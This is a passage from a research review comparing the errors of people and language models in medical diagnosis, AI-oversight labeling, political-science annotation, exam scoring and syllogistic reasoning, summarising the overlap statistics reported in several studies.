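The errors of physicians and models overlap more than those of the editors and the fine-tuned models did. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses.

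Depending on the model, models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, and most often put it first. When a physician omitted the correct diagnosis, a model named it 31% to 51% of the time. Most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

Zöller and colleagues conclude that people and models make different kinds of errors, but their data also show a substantial overlap in the cases the two get wrong. Physicians named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases and did considerably worse where a model had failed. The physician and the model with the fewest omissions both missed the correct diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their errors were independent. These figures imply a correlation (phi) of about 0.3 between their errors, and the value is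 similar for the model with the most omissions.

Groups of five physicians named the correct diagnosis in 78% of all cases, but in only 55% to 65% of the cases where a model had omitted it. The phi between their errors and the models' is between 0.3 and 0.4, no lower than for individual physicians.

Each model had to list five diagnoses, while a physician could stop after one, so some physicians who omitted the correct diagnosis may have considered it but not typed it. Such omissions depend on the physician's habits as well as the difficulty of the case, and they probably make the overlap look smaller than it would with lists of equal length.

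The researchers also compared the first diagnosis on each list. Two models agreed more often than a model and a physician did, and the difference was especially large when both diagnoses were wrong. As with Sonnet and Gemini, a second model would have been less likely than a person to disagree with the first model's mistakes.

### How AI assistance changes the overlap

All these figures describe people who worked without help from the model. Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of helping their raters. In the first, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without showing its confidence in each. In the second, Gemini split the question into subtasks, completed those where its confidence was high and left the others to the rater.

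The committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. But the help changed which items they got right. On items that Sonnet got wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and on items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On items the models got right, committee accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini.

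These figures imply that, with assistance, kappa rose from 0.39 to about 0.61 between the committees and Sonnet, and from 0.41 to about 0.68 between the committees and Gemini. Overall accuracy alone would not reveal this increase. The assisted crowdworkers' errors overlapped with the models' errors about as much as the two models' errors overlapped with each other, or slightly more.

Raters rarely corrected Sonnet. When its leading candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. Gemini's subtasks often left raters little to decide. On CulturalBench, Gemini had already filled in 96% of them, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

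One of the insider-trading reports shows how this could happen. The trading agent told its manager about the tip, and all three unaided raters agreed with the reference label, "not deceptive". Sonnet presented both answers as candidates, with a reason for each, and all three raters who saw them chose "deceptive", though less confidently than the unaided raters had chosen their answer. Both models had also answered "deceptive". On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, where Sonnet tended to accept too much, committee accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and to 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

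Assistance could also cause errors that the model itself did not make. One FACTS question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only its subtasks. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director. Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy on FACTS by 26.3 points, probably in part because the assistants had no web search, unlike the models in the main comparison.

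The comparison is observational. The researchers recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random. The model answers used for scoring also came from separate runs, so they may differ from the answers raters saw. Still, both methods shifted errors substantially in the same direction.

### What a combination of people and models can gain

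Researchers often measure the best that two annotators could do together by oracle accuracy, the share of items that at least one of them gets right. For Sonnet and the unaided committees, it is 78.0%, which is 12.7 points above Sonnet alone. It would have been about 87% if their errors had been independent, so the overlap in their errors lowers it by about nine points.

Lucky guesses raise oracle accuracy, however, even though no real referee could tell when to trust them. On Liar's Bench, Sonnet was right on 46.6% of items. Tossing a coin to choose between "deceptive" and "not deceptive" would give the right answer on half of Sonnet's errors, which would raise oracle accuracy to 73.3%. The committees raised it only to 61.5%, because they were wrong on 72% of the items Sonnet got wrong.

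A real system needs a rule for choosing between the two answers without knowing which is right. Shi and colleagues call this routing and tested it in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points lower than from always using the more accurate source. Over all the test items, the best rule for Sonnet and unaided committees scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for the oracle.

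The rules failed mainly because a model's confidence is a weak guide to its errors. For a randomly chosen pair of Sonnet's answers, one right and one wrong, its stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On unsafe household tasks, a rule based on how consistently Sonnet answered missed 39 corrections from the committees, because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer in all five attempts.

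Zöller and colleagues had more success because they did not have to choose one source. They scored each diagnosis by its rank on every list that contained it, gave more weight to more accurate sources, and added up the scores. Adding one physician improved every model they tested. The medical vocabulary they used contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong diagnoses tend to vary from source to source, while correct ones recur and accumulate points. On a yes-or-no question, there is only one possible wrong answer, so when a person and a model disagree, each answer has one vote.

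An earlier experiment also found a gain from combining people with a model. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 415 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers sort 3,177 sentence segments from biomedical abstracts into five classes, such as background, method and finding. They compared GPT-4 with the workers' combined labels, whereas many earlier studies had compared it with individual workers. They collected 20 labels per segment through each of two interfaces, removed workers who performed badly, and tried eight ways of combining the labels. The highest accuracy from the workers' labels was 81.5%, and GPT-4's was 83.6%. When the researchers added GPT-4's labels to those from the more advanced interface, two of the eight methods were more accurate than GPT-4 alone, at 87.5% and 87.0%.

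The gain shows that the crowd did not make all the same errors as GPT-4. GPT-4 was wrong on 16.4% of segments and the best combination on 12.5%, so the workers' labels must have corrected at least about a quarter of GPT-4's errors. He and colleagues attribute the gain to the crowd being better at recognizing findings and contributions, while GPT-4 was better at all the other classes.

But we can infer little from the gain about how large the overlap was. If we take the best crowd result as the crowd's answer, and assume that the combination was right only where the crowd or GPT-4 was right, then both could have been wrong on anywhere from 0% to 12.5% of the segments, compared with 3.0% if their errors were independent. The corresponding kappa lies between −0.21 and 0.66. A gain of four points is therefore compatible both with less overlap than chance would produce and with as much as the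 assisted crowdworkers had with Sonnet.

### Differences in task, expertise and number of people

The table compares the studies and includes only people who worked without AI assistance. The overlap figures are kappa or phi, which have similar values at these accuracies, and all of them were calculated from published results.

| Task | People | Judgements per item | Human accuracy | Model accuracy | Overlap |
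|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI oversight questions | Crowdworkers | 3 | 62.5% | 65.3% | 0.39 |
| Research pitches | Journal editors and board members | About 3 | 41.6% | 62.9% | 0.03 |
| Research pitches | Junior researchers | About 21 | 40.8% | 62.1% | 0.15 |
| Clinical vignettes | Physicians | 1 | 51% | 46–66% | About 0.3 |
| Clinical vignettes | Physicians | 5 | 78% | 46–66% | 0.3–0.4 |
| Segments of abstracts | Crowdworkers | 20 | 81.5% | 83.6% | −0.21 to 0.66 |

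Expertise does not explain the differences in overlap. Crowdworkers and physicians show a similar overlap with models, while the editors, who are also experts, show almost none. The definition of an error also varies. A physician could list several diagnoses and needed only one to be correct, whereas an editor had to pick the exact tier.

Overlap is somewhat higher on both the pitches and the vignettes when there are more judgements per item. The same is true for Sonnet, whose phi was 0.33 against single raters and 0.41 against committees. But the junior researchers were a different group from the editors, so the rise on the pitches can't be attributed purely to the number of judgements.

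Either fine-tuning or disagreement among the experts could still explain the low overlap on the pitches. This is the only task here for which researchers fine-tuned the models on real outcomes, and the one on which the experts barely agreed with each other. Comparing an untuned model's errors with those of the same editors would help to separate the two explanations. If the errors clearly overlapped, the fine-tuning would be the more likely cause. Gong and colleagues have released the human ratings and the models' predictions, so other researchers could make this comparison without collecting new data.

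## When texts are labeled by written rules, do models and people stumble on the same texts?

Many labeling tasks in social science and content moderation have a codebook but no answer key, so most studies of them count disagreements instead of errors. Models usually disagree about the same texts that people disagree about, but this alone doesn't mean that people and models make the same mistakes.

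One task in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* is to decide whether speeches at the United Nations treat climate change as a security issue. A speaker for the Maldives said environmental damage was threatening "the very survival of our people and the existence of our tiny country". A threat to a country's existence sounds like a security issue, but the passage mentions no conflict or use of force. The people who labeled it disagreed, and neither label is clearly a mistake.

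### Fourteen tasks from political science

The researchers took 14 published political science studies and chose one yes-or-no concept from each, such as negative campaigning or gun control. They drew 100 texts at random from each study's collection. Thirteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B, released in 2024, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, labeled all 1,400 texts. The human coders were the three researchers, doctoral students trained in political science. They used the same codebooks as the models, worked separately and did not discuss difficult cases.

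Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from how often each label occurs, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Among the human coders, alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, where two coders agreed on only 53% of speeches. Some of the speeches they disagreed on contained the praise that members of parliament routinely give each other, and the codebook didn't make clear whether such praise is emotive.

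Alpha can be low even when coders rarely disagree. On a task about commercial issues, two coders agreed on 90% of texts, but alpha was only 0.37 because "yes" was so rare that they would have agreed on most texts by chance.

The researchers divided the tasks into seven with an alpha above 0.4 and seven with an alpha below it.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among human coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
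| Alpha between models and coders, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Texts that split the coders | 135 of 700 | 260 of 700 |
| Disagreement among models where coders were unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models where coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows show Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes". It is the probability that two models drawn at random with replacement give different labels. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. With 13 models, one dissenter gives 0.14 and two give 0.26. The average impurity was therefore about what we would see if two models dissented on each text that split the coders, and one model dissented on half of the other texts.

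The researchers had reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles, so poor reconstructions could have caused some of the disagreement. They therefore repeated the test on three datasets with detailed codebooks written by other people. Models again disagreed more on texts that split the three coders. For two of these datasets, the researchers also had the original coders' individual labels. On one, which concerns nostalgia in party politics, Gini impurity was 0.163 where the original coders agreed and 0.304 where they did not. On the other, the difference was in the same direction but not quite statistically significant.

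### What each test can show

In a second test, the researchers set aside one of the three coders and called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. They then measured how often the models agreed with the coder they had set aside. In the more reliable tasks, agreement was about 89% on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones. In the less reliable tasks, it was 81% on clear texts and 65% on ambiguous ones.

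Part of this fall would occur even if the models found every text easy. Suppose a model is always right, while people are always right on 80 of 100 texts but toss a coin on the other 20. Two coders will disagree on about 10 of those 20 texts. The third coder's agreement with the model will then fall from about 94% on the other 90 texts to 50% on these 10.

When two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third must side with one of them, so the third coder's label is always the majority label. The figures for ambiguous texts therefore show how often the models agreed with the majority, which was about two-thirds of the time. Random guessing would have matched the majority half the time, so the models leaned only moderately toward the more common human reading.

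Gini impurity, which measures how much the models disagreed with each other, is better evidence that people and models find the same texts hard, because the researchers calculated it from the models' labels alone. It was about three times as high on the texts that split the coders as on the other texts. If the texts that split the coders were no harder for the models, it would have been the same for both groups.

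Still, neither test can identify a shared error. If all 13 models and all three coders gave a text the same wrong label, its Gini impurity would be 0 and it would count as clear. And when a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so their disagreement can't be a shared error. Many of their agreements on contested texts may still be shared errors.

Suppose each text has a correct label, and a person and a model each choose it for 60% of hard texts and 95% of easy ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each group. They would disagree on 48% of the hard texts and both be wrong on 16%. On the easy texts, they would disagree on 9.5% and both be wrong on 0.25%. Shared errors would be concentrated in the same texts as disagreements, but this follows only if a correct label exists and each annotator is less likely to choose it on contested texts.

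The models may also be more likely than people to resolve an unclear rule in the same way, perhaps because they learned from similar data. The table implies that two different models disagreed on about 12% of texts in the more reliable tasks and 15% in the less reliable ones, while two human coders disagreed on 13% and 25%. If unclear texts and rules affected every annotator alike, the models would have disagreed with each other nearly as often as the people did on the less reliable tasks. A shared tendency among models would also fit the finding on oversight tasks that two models' errors overlap more with each other than with those of crowdworkers.

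### Difficulty and ambiguity

Annotators can disagree about a text's label because the correct one is hard to find, in which case at least one of them has made an error. They can also disagree because the codebook permits more than one label, and then perhaps nobody has made an error. The researchers favor the second explanation, and two further experiments support it.

In one experiment, researchers rewrote a codebook for deciding whether the advice that US leaders received during Cold War crises concerned an adversary's domestic politics. The new version had clearer definitions, more explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. The same coders and models then labeled the same texts again. Agreement among the coders (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached alphas between 0.54 and 0.64 with the coders. Since the texts hadn't changed,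 they can't have been the only cause of the earlier disagreement. Two of the weaker models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

The coders had written the new rules and already seen the texts, though, so they may have agreed more for reasons that aren't in the codebook. Crowdworkers provide a more independent check. The researchers randomly assigned each of 165 workers to one of the 14 tasks or to the rewritten version, with 20 texts per task. With the rewritten codebook, Gini impurity among crowdworkers fell by 0.13. Their average agreement with the coders on each text rose by only 0.055, which could be chance.

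More agreement does not always mean better labels either. As the researchers acknowledge, a codebook could require "no" for every unclear text, and annotators would then agree more often but measure the concept less well.

The other experiment tested whether experts would agree on the contested texts. Five political scientists who work on the relevant subjects labeled texts from two of the tasks. For each task, they received the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, the same figures as for the three coders. Choosing the texts this way guaranteed a drop in agreement among the models but not among the experts, so the experts' drop suggests that these texts are contestable even for people who know the subject.

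Crowdworkers agreed with each other at about the same low rate on both groups, 60% and 66%. Across all 14 tasks, however, they disagreed more on the texts that divided the models more, with Gini impurity (a measure of disagreement) rising from 0.24 on the texts that divided the models least to 0.38 on those that divided them most. But crowdworkers' agreement with the coders (alpha) averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models, so much of the crowdworkers' disagreement probably came from inattention or misunderstanding that the models did not share.

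A lack of training can also produce disagreement among people. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students classify sentences from TED talks as expressing an emotion, judging someone's behavior or assessing a thing. The students did not reach high agreement, and the models' labels matched a trained linguist's most closely. None of the students was a native English speaker. Their disagreements therefore don't show that the sentences were ambiguous to a more experienced reader.

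### Whether some texts are ambiguous under any question

The political science study tested whether six features of a text, including length, rare words, negation and unclear pronouns, predicted disagreement about its label. Only length clearly predicted disagreement among the coders, and none of the features clearly predicted disagreement among the models. Whether a text is contestable therefore probably depends more on how it relates to a particular rule than on its wording alone. For example, a speech full of parliamentary thanks is hard to label under a codebook on emotive rhetoric, but not under one on taxes.

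Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested the same idea by changing the question but keeping the same texts and people. They used 720 conversations from an Anthropic dataset, each with two possible replies from a model. Thirty-three graduate students rated each reply from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better of the two. Two students labeled each conversation in both formats.

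The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart. About 10% to 13% of items were ambiguous, depending on the format. The two formats had some ambiguous conversations in common, but not many. Their overlap was 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, while unrelated sets of about these sizes would overlap by roughly 0.1 to 0.15. This suggests that ambiguity doesn't depend only on the conversation. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under every format and for every group of annotators, including models.

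This weakens the idea that models and people find the same texts inherently ambiguous. But with only two annotators per item, a large difference may reflect one person's lapse. Nobody repeated the same format to see how often the same items would come up again. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so each student could apply a different standard. The low overlap is therefore compatible with the political science results, in which everyone used the same codebook and still disagreed about some texts.

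### Scoring children's answers

The evidence against models and people stumbling on the same texts is stronger in education. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short answers to the same ten exam questions, each with a rubric. Hardy asked whether models agreed more with human scorers on the questions where human scorers agreed more with each other.

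The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scores in which a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Agreement between human scorers had no detectable effect on agreement between models and people (estimated coefficient 0.00, 95% interval −0.27 to 0.28). Some of the questions that people scored most consistently were among the hardest for the models.

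The contrast with political science arises partly because Hardy compared whole questions, while the tests of contested texts compared individual texts within a task. Suppose 100 children answer each of two questions. On the first, two human scorers disagree about 5 answers, and a model scores 25 wrongly, including those 5. On the second, the scorers disagree about 20 answers, and the model scores exactly those 20 wrongly. The model fails on every contested answer to both questions, yet it does worse on the question that people score more consistently. We therefore can't tell from Hardy's result whether models fail on the particular answers that people disagree about.

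The unit of analysis can't fully explain the differing results, because the political science study also compared whole tasks and found that models agreed less with people where people agreed less with each other. That relation is partly a result of how agreement is measured. When three coders split two to one, a model can match at most two of them, so tasks with many split texts limit how well any model can agree with the coders. The same limit should affect exam questions, since no model can consistently match inconsistent human scores. If Hardy found no relation despite this limit, either other causes of model failure varied enough between questions to hide the relation, or ten questions were too few to reveal it. The 890 results don't make up for having so few questions, because they contain only ten different values for human agreement.

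Children's answers also contain misspellings and fragments that a teacher can often understand but that are unlike most of the text a model has learned from. Models did worse on questions about interpreting a reading passage than on questions about science. Systems that generate text one word at a time, as GPT models do, did worse than systems that process the whole answer in both directions. Hardy attributes the models' failures to unusual spelling, sensitivity to wording and weakness at interpretation, whereas human scorers disagree when a rubric is vague. The study didn't test each of these causes separately, but they would explain why some questions could be easy for people but hard for models.

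"Difficulty" therefore means different things in the two studies. In the political science study, a text is difficult if annotators of the same kind label it differently. In Hardy's analysis, a question is difficult for people if they disagree with each other, but difficult for a model if it disagrees with people. If a model applied the wrong standard with perfect consistency, the question would count as difficult for it only in Hardy's analysis.

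### Disagreements in which one side is wrong

Researchers can test whether a disagreement comes from ambiguity by examining the disputed labels. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) did this for a task in which models and people mark passages and name the problem with each. They looked for errors in translations, propaganda techniques in news articles, and factual or stylistic errors in short texts, such as weather forecasts, generated from data. On the texts generated from data, the best models agreed with crowdworkers about as much as two human annotators agreed with each other.

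Seven of the researchers then judged 216 model annotations of the generated texts and news articles without knowing which model had made them. They considered 49.5% fully correct. Measured in characters, these correct annotations had only 24% overlap with human annotations when the categories had to match, and 51% when categories were ignored. People had therefore not marked roughly half of the text in the models' correct annotations, and had given much of the rest a different category.

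If people had been reliable, most of the models' correct annotations would have matched theirs, so the researchers also judged 108 human annotations of the generated texts. Only 49 (45%) were fully correct. People and models were right about equally often, but their correct annotations overlapped little, which suggests that people often overlooked or misclassified problems that the models had identified correctly.

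The researchers marked only 7 of the 108 human annotations as undecidable, 31 as incorrect, and another 17 as correct except for the category. This suggests that ambiguity explains a minority of the problems, although some of the category disputes may come from unclear definitions. The models also made plain errors, such as claiming that wind speeds were missing from data that contained them.

These figures are rough because the sample included equal numbers of model annotations from each category, which overrepresents rare categories, and only one person judged each annotation. But the figures show that models can agree with people as well as people agree with each other, even when each makes many errors that the other doesn't. Equal agreement is therefore weak evidence that ambiguity is the cause.

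Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, examined disagreements under much more detailed rules. At Cisco, they wrote definitions of harmful content for labeling conversations with AI systems. The definition of harassment alone is more than 300 lines long. Human annotators and three leading models, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, applied the same definitions to 392 conversations from a safety benchmark.

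The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 failed to get a unanimous label from three annotators when they judged whether someone intended harm.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

In 91 cases, most of the people gave one label and most of the models gave the other. Berlin and Swanda examined all of them and found two recurring human failures. Annotators often assigned a conversation to one category, such as financial harm, and did not also mark it as non-violent crime, although the rules required a separate decision for each category. They also flagged content that looked harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without checking the conditions in the definition.

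Both are errors under the written rules, and the models mostly avoided them. But Berlin and Swanda wrote the rules and were arguing for using models. They don't say how many of the 91 cases the models got wrong, and their method excluded every case in which both majorities made the same error.

On another set of conversations, from real ChatGPT users, the three models disagreed with each other 191 times under the detailed definitions. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these disagreements and found that most were genuinely ambiguous. The models had cited different provisions of the same document, all of them real. For example, one rule might cover slurs while another exempted educational material. When rules are long and detailed, people seem to disagree with models mainly because people don't apply all the rules, while the leading models seem to disagree with each other because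 some of the rules conflict.

Smaller models made errors more like those of the human annotators. In 93% of the disagreements between GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not. Nano often reacted to harmful words without applying the exceptions, so it treated fictional characters as real targets. The annotators also tended to flag surface-level harm, but the comparison involved different conversations, so it can't show whether they and Nano would fail on the same ones.

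### Separating shared ambiguity from shared error

Disagreement within each group identifies some kinds of difficulty and misses others.

| | Models agree with each other | Models disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| People agree with each other | An easy text, a shared error, or an error by one group | A text that is hard mainly for models |
| People disagree with each other | A text that is hard mainly for people | Shared ambiguity or shared difficulty |

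Shared ambiguity is easier to find than consistent shared errors, because it produces disagreement in both groups. The political science study found many such texts, and the rewritten codebook shows that unclear rules caused at least some of the disagreement. Consistent shared errors produce agreement, so the mislabeled texts look the same as easy ones. To find these errors, someone has to decide the correct label without relying on either group's labels.

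A common cause can also lead people and models to resolve an ambiguity in the same way. If a codebook doesn't say whether a threat to a country's survival is a security issue, people and models may all decide that it is. Their labels would agree, and all would be defensible under the codebook as written. They would be shared errors only if the researcher had meant something narrower. Whether such a text counts as ambiguous or as a shared error may therefore depend on a decision the researcher hasn't yet made.

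This is a problem for the political science study's recommendation that people review the texts on which models disagree. Such a review will find unclear rules efficiently, but it will miss texts on which all the models make the same mistake. The study also proposes reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous. If 300 of 1,000 texts are clearly "yes" and 100 are ambiguous, the true share of "yes" is between 30% and 40%, depending on how the ambiguous ones are counted. In its basic form, this range assumes that the labels on the other 900 texts are correct. If people and models had wrongly answered "no" on 150 of those, the true share would be at least 45%, and no one could tell from the labels.

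Researchers would therefore also need to review a random sample of the texts on which everyone agreed, preferably with experts who had not seen the earlier labels. If everyone had mislabeled 2% of those texts, reviewers would have to read about 150 of them to have a 95% chance of coming across at least one mislabeled text.

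## When both are wrong, do they give the same wrong answer for the same reason?

Logic puzzles are useful for studying cases where people and models are both wrong because their correct answers can be proved, whereas people can disagree about which label a codebook requires. The best-studied puzzles are syllogisms, which give two premises about three groups. The solver must say what, if anything, follows about the two groups that don't appear together in a premise.

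### A syllogism that most people get wrong

Suppose that no artists are bakers and that all bakers are chemists. What follows about artists and chemists?

Given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The correct conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, since the bakers are chemists (assuming there are some bakers). *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) used data from 139 people who chose among eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". Only 3% of their answers to this syllogism were correct.

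At least three habits could produce the usual wrong answer, "no artists are chemists". *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2024) describes the first two. People sometimes reverse a premise and read "all bakers are chemists" as if all chemists were bakers, in which case no artists could be chemists. They also favor conclusions that resemble the premises, and this one resembles "no artists are bakers". Third, when the premises run from artists to bakers to chemists, people prefer a conclusion that starts with artists, but the correct one starts with chemists.

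Two people, or a person and a model, could give the same wrong answer for different reasons. To find the reason, researchers have to change the item. For example, they could reword "No bakers are artists" as "No artists are bakers", which means the same thing. If people did better with the new wording, the order of the terms must have contributed to their errors.

### Causes that people and models can share

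The table lists four possible causes of a shared error. They differ in whether they lead to the same wrong answer.

| Cause | Example | Same wrong answer? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading cue | The stove is on, but the soup is on the table | Usually, because the cue suggests one answer | Remove the cue |
| A belief common in human text | A bad argument has a conclusion that everyone accepts | Usually, because the belief favors one answer | Replace familiar words with invented ones |
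| Missing knowledge | Neither knows who directed a film | Often not, unless one guess is tempting | Supply the fact |
| Unclear instructions | A codebook doesn't say whether polite praise is emotive | Only if both resolve the rule in the same way | Rewrite the rule |

Other causes affect only people or only models. People get tired, lose concentration and rush. Models read text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters, so a model can miscount the letters in a simple word. Models can also change their answers when a researcher rewords the question. These causes lead to shared errors only when the other annotator happens to get the same item wrong for a different reason.

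### Which syllogisms models failed in 2023

Eisape and colleagues tested four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on all 64 types of syllogism, with 30 different sets of words for each type. They told the models to think step by step. The models almost never answered "nothing follows", although this is correct for 37 of the 64 types, so the researchers focused on the other 27. On these, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time.

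PaLM 2 struggled only with syllogisms that people also found hard. All four models did badly on the type about artists, bakers and chemists. But the larger models solved some syllogisms that most people failed, such as "some bakers are artists, no bakers are chemists", from which it follows that some artists are not chemists. It was therefore easier to predict human errors from PaLM 2's errors than the reverse.

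On most hard syllogisms, people's wrong answers vary. On a few, nearly everyone chooses the same wrong conclusion, and in the three clearest cases, the PaLM 2 models' answers were also unusually consistent for their low accuracy. This shows that the models kept repeating a wrong answer, but not that it was the one people gave. Human and model answers were fairly highly correlated across all responses, but those correlations include correct answers as well as errors.

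The subset result has two limits. On the 37 types of syllogism where nothing follows, the models scored close to 0%. People were also reluctant to say that nothing follows, but much less so, so the models failed many items that some people got right. This was partly an effect of the prompt, since a different prompt did elicit "nothing follows". The result also didn't hold for Meta's Llama 2 models, which failed some syllogisms that people find easy, such as "some artists are bakers, all bakers are chemists".

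To find out why the errors occur, Eisape and colleagues compared PaLM 2 with a computer simulation of human reasoning. The simulation generates a few individuals who fit the premises, draws a conclusion from them, and may then search for a counterexample. With the artists and bakers, it could go wrong by never generating an artist who is also a chemist. The larger models' answers looked more like those the simulation gives when it searches for counterexamples. But the analysis assumed that models use the same strategies as people, so it can't show that they do.

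### Believable conclusions

People accept an invalid argument more often when its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call a content effect. One example is "All students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays." People accept this more often than "All students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors," which is invalid for the same reason.

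Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new syllogisms to people and to several models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. People and all the models were more accurate when belief and logic supported the same answer. Both groups erred mainly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

The researchers also compared accuracy on individual syllogisms, because an average effect of this kind doesn't show that people and models failed on the same ones. Models were more accurate on the syllogisms that people got right more often, even after controlling for the experimental condition, such as whether the conclusion was believable (t = 4.98, with 345 degrees of freedom). If we treat this as an ordinary regression, it corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.26. The same calculation gives about 0.12 on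 a simpler task, with questions such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. People and models therefore shared some difficulties beyond the general effect of belief, but the relationship was weak.

The same study also found that people and models gave different wrong answers to the same problem. In the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the solver must choose two to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule. People tend to choose D and 3, the two symbols in the rule. Models made this error less often than people, but more often chose F with one of the numbers. This difference depended partly on how the researchers scored the models. Without one statistical correction, the models' errors were sometimes closer to the human ones.

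Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models could acquire content effects by copying the bad inferences that people write down. Or models may learn from mostly believable text that believable conclusions are usually right, much as people might learn it from experience. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by removing bad arguments from the training data. This should weaken the effect if models copy mistakes, but make little difference if they learn from believable text in general.

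A content effect in a model doesn't always match one in people on the same test. Ozeki and colleagues compared models with 440 people on 80 multiple-choice syllogisms. In English, GPT-3.5 got 72.5% right when everything in the syllogism agreed with common beliefs, but only 25% when something conflicted with them. People took the original Japanese test and did better on the second group, scoring 59.7% compared with 51.2% on the first. The two groups may have differed in logical difficulty, so the human scores don't show that conflict with beliefs helps people. But GPT-3.5's apparently humanlike bias would have predicted poorly where these people went wrong.

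### What has changed with newer models

The best recent models show almost none of this bias. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was under 2 points for the strongest models but almost 47 for one of the weaker ones.

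These figures may not measure belief alone. Half of the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs", and the researchers grouped the conclusions of those syllogisms with the unbelievable ones. A model that answered "invalid" too often would appear to have a belief bias. The researchers also scored the models against an answer key rather than people's answers to the same items, so the study can't update the subset result from 2023. No one seems to have repeated that comparison with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

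Engineers can also remove belief from the decision. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition on 960 syllogisms that penalizes systems for content bias. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in which a language model translates the sentences into logical formulas and a theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. The conclusion's believability doesn't affect the prover's result, so the remaining errors should come mostly from bad translations, which is not how people usually fail.

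On other kinds of reasoning, reasoning models still tend to fail where people do. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) covers 160 items that require inferring a likely explanation. People scored 82.5% on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Since the human average was 78.8%, the model must have been right on about 89% of items. These figures give an error consistency (kappa) of about 0.24 between the model and a single person, based on only about 17 model errors.

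### Evidence about the reasons

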